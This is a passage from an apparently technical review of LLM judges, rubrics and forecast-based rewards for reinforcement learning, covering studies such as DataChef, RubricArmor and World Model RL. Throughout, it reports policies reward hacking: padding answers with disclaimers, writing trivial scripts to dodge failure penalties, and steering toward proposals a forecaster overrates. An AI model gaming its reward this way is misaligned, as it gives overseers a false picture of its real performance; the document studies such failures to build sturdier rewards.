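The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which give 90.2% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

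Answers that met more of the "containing" criteria made more factual claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and nobody has yet retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics to confirm the cause.

The judges without rubrics were not entirely neutral either. Their prompt listed the five qualities in the table and included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions count against the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, while its score by the physicians' rubrics rose by nearly half. Without ratings from patients or doctors, it is hard to say how much worse the long answers really are.

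The four runs also allow a rough estimate of how much the judge and the criteria each contributed to the loss. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge therefore reduced the loss by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. The remaining loss is an upper limit on the damage from the criteria, because gpt-oss-120b still makes some errors.

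### More accurate verdicts can train a worse policy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that accuracy is only part of what makes a judge useful, so replacing a faulty judge with a more accurate one may not be enough. They trained two small policies with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, and tested every resulting policy on four sets of medical and science questions, which gives 16 comparisons for each change to the judge's instructions.

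In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 cases, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. But measured against three stronger models, gpt-oss-20b's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating off by one point still gets 90% of the credit. Many of the differences between policies were also no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

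This is probably because ratings leave fewer groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Grading many criteria at once produces more of them. When Qwen2.5-3B graded all the criteria for a science answer in one call, 33.8% of one policy's groups had identical rewards, compared with 2.6% with a separate call for each criterion. The policy trained with separate calls also did slightly better on both science tests.

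Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of the 16 cases. When a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation may lead to a mistaken verdict.

An average over 100 items rarely produces exact ties, so DataChef has less need of finer ratings to break them. But its labels are still coarse, so replacing an adequate item with an excellent one doesn't raise a script's score.

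### Repairing the criteria

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for holes in a rubric before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats an attack and a repair for up to seven rounds:

1. One LLM writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious flaw.
2. The rubric's judge confirms that the answer passes.
3. Another LLM, which has no access to the rubric, confirms the flaw.
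4. A third LLM revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of paired responses. A judge using them picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that an LLM wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The improvement came from better criteria, since their number hardly grew.

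They then trained three policies with each set of rubrics. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by less than a point. It also had the best average result on difficult HealthBench questions, which were unrelated to the training prompts.

Better criteria can also reduce the judge's errors. RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts needed to check it, so the judge relies less on its own knowledge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the repaired rubrics raised accuracy on one benchmark from 63.4% to 71.5%. A vague criterion causes errors that look like the judge's fault, which makes the two sources of error harder to separate.

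*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had the same difficulty when it tested LLM-written rubrics on impossible tasks, where a good rubric should favour an honest answer over one written to exploit it. On 45 selected tasks, even the best rubric writer had an exploitation rate of 36%, while rubrics based on a list of permitted and prohibited claims had a rate of 0%. But the rate for one rubric writer ranged from 33% to 76% when the researchers changed only the set-up of the model that checked the results.

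The way the criteria are added up can also be at fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with unrequested advice. The paper groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when an answer meets every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the quality lost in training, with the wording of the criteria unchanged. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length was probably a symptom of the loss there, not its cause.

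DataChef already combines its checks this way within an item, but across items it uses an ordinary average.

Some attempts to fix a rubric make matters worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. On medical questions, its late reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unmodified rubric, and the method may have put extra weight on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. Writing the rubric from a reference answer seems to help. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without one.

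### Correct items that teach nothing

In DataChef, the four checks serve as the rubric. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that errors by its judge, gpt-oss-120b, are a moderate problem, though they tested the model on answers to questions, not on training data. The rest of the problem may lie in the criteria.

A training item can be valid, well formatted, correct and relevant, and still teach the model almost nothing. Fine-tuning makes each token of the item's answer more likely, and the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An item whose answer tokens have p near 0.99 therefore teaches the model much less than one whose tokens have p near 0.20, since 1 − p is about 0.01 for the first and 0.80 for the second. If both items meet the four criteria, the judge would be right to pass both.

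Now take two recipes with 100 sampled items each, and suppose that the judge makes no mistakes:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 98 | 85 |
| Correct items the model can already answer | 90 | 30 |
| Correct items that are new to the model | 8 | 55 |
| Reward | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Recipe A gets the higher reward, but B probably trains the better model, unless B's 15 wrong answers do a lot of damage. Items the model can already answer may still teach it an output format, but a few dozen are usually enough for that. A panel of stronger judges would give the same rewards and find nothing wrong.

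DataChef's criteria are also unbalanced, but in the opposite direction from the medical rubrics, which rewarded content and produced long answers with more false claims. Three of DataChef's four checks mainly penalise faults, and only the check for fit to the task measures what an item contributes, so these criteria would be more likely to produce short, safe, easy items.

Judges without a rubric help less here than they did with medical answers, because a judge can see that an answer is bloated by reading it but can't tell from an item alone whether it is new to the model. One way to check is to have the model attempt each sampled question, say eight times, and multiply the item's label by the share of failed attempts. This would take 800 short answers per recipe, which is far less computation than fine-tuning. If the model always solves the items it knows and never solves the others, recipe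 A's reward falls to 0.08 and recipe B's to 0.55.

However, this repair would give the judge's errors more weight in the reward. A model rarely reproduces a wrong answer, so an item with a wrong answer looks hard. If the judge passed three such items in a recipe like A, they would account for about 3% of the original reward but more than a quarter of the new one. A policy could then raise its reward by producing items with wrong answers that the judge accepts.

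## Reinforcement learning runs checked against real performance

Testing whether a change to the reward, such as favouring items the model can't yet solve, improves the data requires training models on that data. Few projects have trained a policy on a proxy reward and then measured actual downstream performance. DataChef did this with an LLM judge as the reward, and other projects have used a small trained model or LLM forecasts.

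### DataChef's recipes on real benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared their trained policy, DataChef-32B, with four other systems, including a pair in which Qwen3-Next-80B plans the recipe and Kimi-K2 writes the code. Each system wrote 32 recipes per evaluation task, and the judge scored them all. The researchers then picked one recipe at random from those that had produced usable data, fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on its data and ran the benchmark.

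Three of the six tasks (physics, competition maths and programming) come from domains that the policy's training covered through other benchmarks, and the other three (climate science, finance and Chinese idioms) from new domains. The benchmark scores below are scaled so that the best single existing dataset for each task scores 100.

| System | Judge score, familiar domains | Benchmark, familiar domains | Judge score, new domains | Benchmark, new domains |
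|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.3 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.8 | 83.7 | 31.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Next with Kimi-K2 | 55.4 | 78.6 | 34.9 | 68.0 |
| DataChef-32B | 64.0 | 89.3 | 44.1 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.0 | 91.2 | 47.6 | 76.6 |

In the new domains, the judge ranks the five systems in the same order as the benchmarks. In the familiar domains, Kimi-K2's judge score is less than half that of the Qwen3-Next pair, but its benchmark score is higher.

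Failed scripts may explain this. The judge score counts a failed recipe as zero, while the benchmark score always comes from a recipe that ran. If only half of Kimi-K2's recipes ran, the working ones would have an average judge score of 49.6, not far below the pair's 55.4. The judge score therefore mixes how often a system delivers any data with how good that data is, and Chen and colleagues don't report the failure rates needed to separate the two.

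Chance also has a large effect on the benchmark scores, since each comes from one recipe per task. The maths benchmark, AIME 2025, has 30 questions. The five systems scored 13.3, 20.0, 23.3, 30.0 and 30.0, which all correspond to whole numbers of questions. This suggests that each system answered each question once, although the paper describes an average over eight answers. If so, a score of 30 has a standard error of about 8 points.

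On the idiom task, the judge's high correlation with benchmark scores on existing datasets did not carry over to new recipes. The correlation was 0.83 on existing datasets, the judge's highest for any task there, but only 0.17 across the five systems' new recipes. Kimi-K2's recipe had a judge score of 23.1 and a benchmark score of 3.9, while DataChef's had 7.9 and 20.5. The base model scores 14.2 on the benchmark without fine-tuning, so Kimi-K2's recipe made it worse. Failed scripts and single recipes could account for much of the drop in correlation.

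### One policy, very different recipes

On AIME, the randomly chosen DataChef recipe scored 30.0, and another recipe by the same policy scored 66.7, twice the score of the official Qwen3-1.7B model. To find the better recipe, Chen and colleagues took the eight with the highest judge scores out of 32, and a human expert chose one of them. The expert checked that the data matched the benchmark's format, that each question included the text needed to answer it, and that the processing steps made sense.

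The selected recipe beat the random one on all six tasks. The average rose from 89.3 to 130.3 in the familiar domains and from 75.4 to 92.2 in the new ones. Chen and colleagues call the selected recipes an oracle, meaning the best possible choice, but they did not train models on the other recipes, so one of those may have been better.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the judge and how much from the expert, who could also examine the whole processing pipeline, which is not part of the judge's input. Separating the two contributions would require at least one more set of training runs, using the recipe with the highest judge score and without the expert.

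The paper's strongest claims also depend on the selected recipes. With randomly chosen recipes, DataChef did better than selecting from manually cleaned data by DEITA score in the familiar domains (89.3 against 70.5) but worse in the new domains (75.4 against 92.4). The selected AIME recipe beat the official model, but the selected recipes for physics and programming scored 10.4 and 10.3, compared with the official model's 20.8 and 25.7.

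### How much the judge's labels added

Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned from 5,000 example recipes that other LLMs had written. Chen and colleagues used a smaller, 8-billion-parameter policy to test what each stage contributed. In one run, they replaced the judge's average with a reward of 1 for every valid recipe.

| Training of the 8B policy | Judge score, familiar domains | Judge score, new domains |
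|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge, no examples | 32.9 | 23.9 |
| Examples, then a constant reward | 62.7 | 44.1 |
| Examples, then the judge's reward | 63.2 | 46.8 |

Reinforcement learning with the judge's reward raised the 8B policy's score by an average of 3.6 points to 55.0, which implies a starting score of about 51.4. The constant reward raised it to 53.4, only 1.6 points less, so more than half of the gain needed no quality labels.

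A constant reward can teach the policy only to write recipes that produce valid data. The labels account for at most the remaining 1.6 points in the table, and the same judge measured those points, so they may partly reflect a better fit to its preferences. These results support a much smaller role for the judge than Chen and colleagues give it when they conclude that the policy relies on it to tell useful recipes from merely executable ones.

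Reinforcement learning raised the 32B policy's judge score by 3.7 points. The paper gives no benchmark score for the policy before this stage, so it doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning led to better trained models.

In the table of five systems, each extra point of judge score went with about 0.5 extra benchmark points in the familiar domains and 1.1 in the new ones. As a rough guess, then, 3.7 extra points of judge score would correspond to a gain of 2 to 4 benchmark points, on the scale where the best existing dataset counts as 100. A comparison of single recipes could easily miss a gain that small. If benchmark results varied between recipes with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take about 175 recipes from each policy. That is 350 fine-tuning runs, less than 1% of the 40,000 needed to use the true reward throughout.

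A higher average also might not give users a better recipe, because they can sample 32 and keep the best. When Si and colleagues trained a policy on real results, its average proposal improved but its best one did not.

The run without example recipes went wrong in a different way. Its judge scores rose well above those of the untrained policy, but its scripts used few processing operations. Chen and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because a trivial script rarely crashes and so avoids the penalty for failure. This is plausible, but they did not train models on these recipes to see how bad they were. A simple script can be good if it picks the right source, since the benchmark scores of 100 came from single datasets that people had only filtered and formatted.

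### Rewards from a small trained model

Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, used a reward that includes actual training. Their policy is a small neural network that selects about 5% of an existing dataset:

1. An algorithm sorts the dataset into 64 clusters of similar examples.
2. The policy adds one cluster at a time until it has three or four.
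3. After each addition, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 64 examples from every chosen cluster. The reward depends on how much its loss on validation data falls.
4. At the end, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trains on the selected data and takes the real test.

The reward is 5 − 2 ln(2 × loss), so halving the loss always adds 1.39 points, whether the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 or from 0.2 to 0.1. This reward is still a proxy, because it comes from a smaller model, far fewer examples and a loss instead of an accuracy.

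The next table shows the larger model's test accuracy in percent. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, Google Play is a set of app reviews to classify by sentiment, MetaHate tests hate speech detection, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. DQN, like PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The exploration bonus rewards the policy for trying unfamiliar selections.

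| Training data | ANLI | Google Play | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 64.8 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 49.4 |
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| 5% with the highest loss | 57.4 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| 5% with the lowest loss | 57.1 | 22.6 | 77.8 | 23.0 |
| Best of several random selections by reward | 55.6 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| DQN | 57.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
| DQN with exploration bonus | 35.3 | 63.8 | 70.9 | 44.2 |
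| PPO | 54.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| PPO with pretraining | 56.2 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 55.8 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 45.7 |
| DynaDQN | 53.0 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 45.1 |
| CLIMB-Disc | 53.8 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 41.7 |

In the paper's table, the learned policies did worse than random selection in 9 of 28 cases across the four datasets and tied in one, although the paper states that all of them consistently beat it. On MetaHate, five of the seven did worse than a random 5%, and DynaDQN scored 22 points lower.

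Light use of the same reward was safer. Scoring several random selections and keeping the best was never worse than a single random selection, and gained up to 2.8 points. The learned methods had larger gains and larger losses. That pattern fits the theory of over-optimisation, but poor search could also explain it. Jha and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final selections, not their rewards, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart. A high reward with low accuracy would mean that the reward was misleading, while a low reward would mean that the algorithm had failed to find good selections.

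CLIMB-Disc has the best result on MetaHate and DynaDQN the worst, although both save training runs by training a second network to predict the reward. DynaDQN adds the predictions to the policy's training data at half the weight of measured rewards. CLIMB-Disc uses them only to choose which selections to measure. In each round it predicts the rewards of 128 untried selections, measures the rewards of the 32 with the highest predictions, and retrains the network on the results. If the network overrates a selection, CLIMB-Disc is therefore likely to measure it soon, and retraining can correct the error. Jha and colleagues suspect that inaccurate predictions hurt DynaDQN's performance.

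Some of the gains also depended on which model and metric produced the reward. The 88.0 for PPO with pretraining matches a run whose reward came from an even smaller model, with 125 million parameters. With the 600-million-parameter model, the result was 73.1, about the same as random selection. CLIMB-Disc's 68.4 on Google Play matches a run that used the small model's accuracy as the reward, which takes much longer to compute than validation loss. Using validation loss gave 65.6. Training a real model to compute the reward did not make the reward reliable, although a reward closer to the final test did help on Google Play.

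### Training on forecast scores

World Model RL (Yang et al., August 2026) trains an LLM agent to write machine learning programs for Kaggle competitions. The true reward is the program's percentile on the competition leaderboard, from 0 to 1. Another LLM predicts this score from the task description and the code.

The forecaster is a frozen copy of the agent's model, Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters, and it works by prompting alone. Because it is no stronger than the agent, the agent cannot be improving simply by imitating a better model. The forecaster runs eight separate checks on each program. Seven look for reasons the program might crash, run out of time or produce an invalid submission, such as a missing file or a wrong column name. The eighth rates the quality of the solution.

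Yang and colleagues split the error of a forecast into two parts:

forecast = true score + bias + noise

The bias is the error that would remain after averaging many forecasts for the same program, and the noise is the rest of a forecast's error. If a program's true score is 0.50 and its forecasts average 0.62, the bias is +0.12. A single forecast of 0.57 then has noise of −0.05.

They then prove an upper limit on how far the policy can remain from the best possible average score after T training steps:

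gap ≤ (1 − γμ/4)ᵀ × initial gap + (32M² ÷ μ) × B² + (4Lγ ÷ μ) × V

Here γ is the size of each training step, B the largest bias for any program, and V the variance of an update, which grows with the noise. M, μ and L are constants that describe the policy and the shape of the objective. The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues, and smaller steps reduce the third. The middle term, which comes from bias, contains neither T nor γ, so longer training and smaller steps can't reduce it.

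The formula shows why bias matters more than noise, but it guarantees little in practice. The proof assumes that the objective has no local peaks or plateaus below the best score, which is unlikely for an LLM. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the middle term is also at least 256B² times the initial gap, so the formula can guarantee an improvement over the starting policy only if B is below 1/16. A forecaster that typically gives 0.5 to even one kind of program that crashes already has a B of 0.5. Training can still succeed without the guarantee.

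The proof also confirms that only differences in bias within a group reach the policy.

### Correcting forecasts with a few real runs

To reduce both errors, Yang and colleagues run the programs in about 10% of the groups. Each of these programs then has a forecast and a real score, and the system uses the pairs in two ways.

It first fits a curve that converts forecasts into real scores. The only restriction is that the curve cannot fall as the forecast rises. In the invented example below, programs with forecasts of 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 had the average real scores in the second column. The two middle scores are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their mean, 0.25. The last two columns show the advantages (score minus group mean) in a later group with the same four forecasts.

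| Forecast | Average real score | Corrected score | Advantage before correction | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.25 | +0.15 |

The correction shrinks the exaggerated differences and removes a preference that the real runs did not support. Unlike the fixed correction of a judge's pass rate, it can change the advantages even if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the curve can be nonlinear.

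The curve cannot rank a program above one with a higher forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.7 to neural networks and 0.3 to decision trees when both have a true score of 0.4. A single curve for all programs can at best give the two equal scores, and if forecasts are informative for other programs, it will still score neural networks higher. The proof that the bias term shrinks towards zero assumes that the bias depends only on a program's true score, which excludes such cases.

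The second correction gives groups with real scores more weight in the update. The weight is 1 plus the ratio of the forecaster's current squared error to its squared error at the end of a warm-up phase, up to a maximum of 4. If one of a step's eight groups has real scores and the error hasn't changed since the warm-up, that group has a weight of 2 and makes up 2 ÷ (2 + 7) = 22% of the total weight instead of 12.5%.

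Yang and colleagues argue that training falls back on real runs if the forecasts turn out to be useless. This would happen because useless forecasts flatten the curve, giving all programs in a forecast group nearly the same corrected score. Their advantages would then be close to zero, and the real groups would determine the direction of the update. The weights alone would not achieve this, since the one real group has at most 36% of the total weight.

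### Real performance with and without the correction

Yang and colleagues tested the trained agents on 14 held-out competitions from MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle tasks, and on 60 tasks from a second benchmark, DSBench. All scores are average leaderboard percentiles from real runs.

| Reward during training | GPU-hours, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 4B | DSBench, 4B | GPU-hours, 9B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 9B |
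|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Forecasts only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Forecasts corrected with real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on an LLM's forecasts alone produced 71% of the improvement that training on real runs did on MLE-Dojo, for both agents. On DSBench, it produced 70% for one agent and 56% for the other. It used less than a third of the GPU-hours. This is the clearest evidence so far that a policy can earn a higher true reward after training only on an LLM's predictions of that reward.

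Such small forecasters worked surprisingly well, given that much larger models pick the better of two working programs only about 60% of the time. Much of the useful signal may come from the seven checks for failures, since an agent that starts at the 7th percentile can gain a lot by writing programs that run. A training run with a constant reward for valid submissions, like the one in the DataChef experiments, would show how much the quality forecasts add.

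A second set of runs tested the two corrections separately. All four rows use the same mixture of forecasts and real scores.

| Corrections | MLE-Dojo, 4B | DSBench, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| More weight for real scores | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Fitted curve | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Both | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

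Simply mixing real scores into the training added between 0.6 and 2.2 points over forecasts alone, but the agents still did worse than those trained only on real runs. The fitted curve helped more than the weights, as one would expect if bias is the larger problem. Agents trained with the curve but not the weights beat those trained only on real runs.

The theory cannot explain why the corrected mixture beat real runs. In the paper's model, a forecast group is at least as noisy as a real one, so eight real groups should give an update at least as accurate as one real group and seven forecast ones. Forecasts may have an advantage the model leaves out, such as being unaffected by the luck of a single run. The lead of 1.2 to 3.1 points could also be partly due to chance. Each score averages eight attempts per task, which reduces the effect of luck during testing but not differences between training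 runs. The reduction in compute is much less likely to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a model that controls a simulated robot arm, using a video model's estimates of progress instead of the forecasts. The success rate rose from 37.4% to 38.3% with real outcomes alone, to 39.2% with estimates alone, and to 41.2% with both.

### Replacing only some of the real runs

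*Beyond Static Pipelines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses real rewards for most outputs and an LLM judge for the rest. Its policy chooses which modules to combine to turn a question into a database query. The usual reward comes from running the modules and checking the query's result. With a fixed probability, the judge instead compares the chosen combination with a baseline.

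| Share of rewards from the judge | Accuracy on Spider | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7 | 63.6 |
| 10% | 85.1 | 64.5 |
| 30% | 80.3 | 61.5 |

A small share of judged rewards helped on both benchmarks, but a larger share did harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge gives useful credit to partly correct combinations, until its errors add up. The exact share at which judged rewards become harmful is uncertain because there is only one result per setting.

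The reward scale may have made those errors worse. A correct query earns between 3 and 3.5 points, and one that runs but returns the wrong result earns 0. A combination that the judge prefers to the baseline also earns between 3 and 3.5, whether or not its query would have been correct. If a group mixes judged and real rewards, GRPO's subtraction of the group mean no longer cancels out the judge's leniency, because that leniency raises only some of the candidates' scores. Yang and colleagues avoid this by scoring each group from a single source.

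### Forecasts that turn against the policy

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the accuracy of a cheap reward changes during training, which the results above do not show. Their policy, a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters, proposes changes to how a small language model is built or trained, and the true reward is the resulting improvement in validation loss. Training the small model to test one proposal can take 45 GPU-hours, so real rewards for the 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning project would cost over $16 million.

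GPT-6 Sol forecast the improvements instead, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At several points in training, the researchers took a set of held-out situations, ran four of the policy's proposals for each, and compared the forecasts with the measured improvements.

With the same 100 experiments in the prompt throughout, the forecaster picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at step 16, but only 37% of the time by step 128. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so harder comparisons alone cannot explain a figure this low. The policy had learned to make proposals that the forecaster systematically overrated.

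The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare the advantages computed from forecasts with those computed from real results. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two sets point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposite directions. The similarity fell from 0.69 to −0.42. By the end, a typical update was making worse proposals more likely.

One mistake shows how this happened. For one family of models, the forecaster expected a change to the optimiser to bring a clear gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on a normalised scale, but the real effect was −1.46. By step 64, the policy had raised this kind of proposal from 30% to 79% of its proposals for that family.

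To fix this, Lin and colleagues ran the policy's proposals with the highest forecasts after steps 16, 40 and 64, about 100 in total, and added the results to the forecaster's prompt. The forecasts then stayed right for 61% to 69% of pairs, and the cosine similarity stayed between 0.50 and 0.71. The share of the harmful optimiser change fell to 8%. A new result in the prompt can lower the forecasts for one kind of proposal without changing the others, which Yang and colleagues' curve cannot do.

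The choice of proposals to run mattered a great deal. For all the trained policies in the next table, the forecasts were based on 200 real experiments. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Real experiments available to the forecaster | Average real gain of the policy's proposals |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | −7.9 |
| 100 initial ones and 100 random proposals from the policy | 10.8 |
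| 200 random ones from before training | 14.8 |
| 100 initial ones and the policy's 100 top-rated proposals | 17.1 |

Running random proposals from the current policy was worse than starting with more experiments. Lin and colleagues think that random choices miss the overrated ideas that training is about to reinforce, and can add misleading results. The policy with 200 fixed experiments still improved greatly by step 96, so a forecaster that never gets new results can be worth using for a while, although it is hard to know when to stop.

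The whole project, including reinforcement learning, cost $56,100. The trained policy also did better than GPT-6 Sol itself, whose proposals had an average gain of 6.5.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about which outputs to label when true labels are limited. It studies a judge that researchers correct once, before they train a policy against it. When they corrected the judge using outputs from the current policy, the policy exploited the judge's remaining error during training. Using the same number of labels on outputs closer to those of a policy already optimised for the judge reduced reward hacking. The true labels in the paper's clinical experiments came from another LLM, so this is weaker evidence than Lin and colleagues' training runs.

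Rewards from a judge do not always become less accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct, then compared the estimates with an answer key. The average reward over all 25,600 answers stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no upward drift. The task was unusually favourable because the judge estimated the same quantity the researchers cared about, one answer at a time. The run was also short. It continued past step 64, after which Lin and colleagues' forecasts became much too optimistic, but the policies that learned to mislead Liu and colleagues' reference judge needed at least 700 steps.
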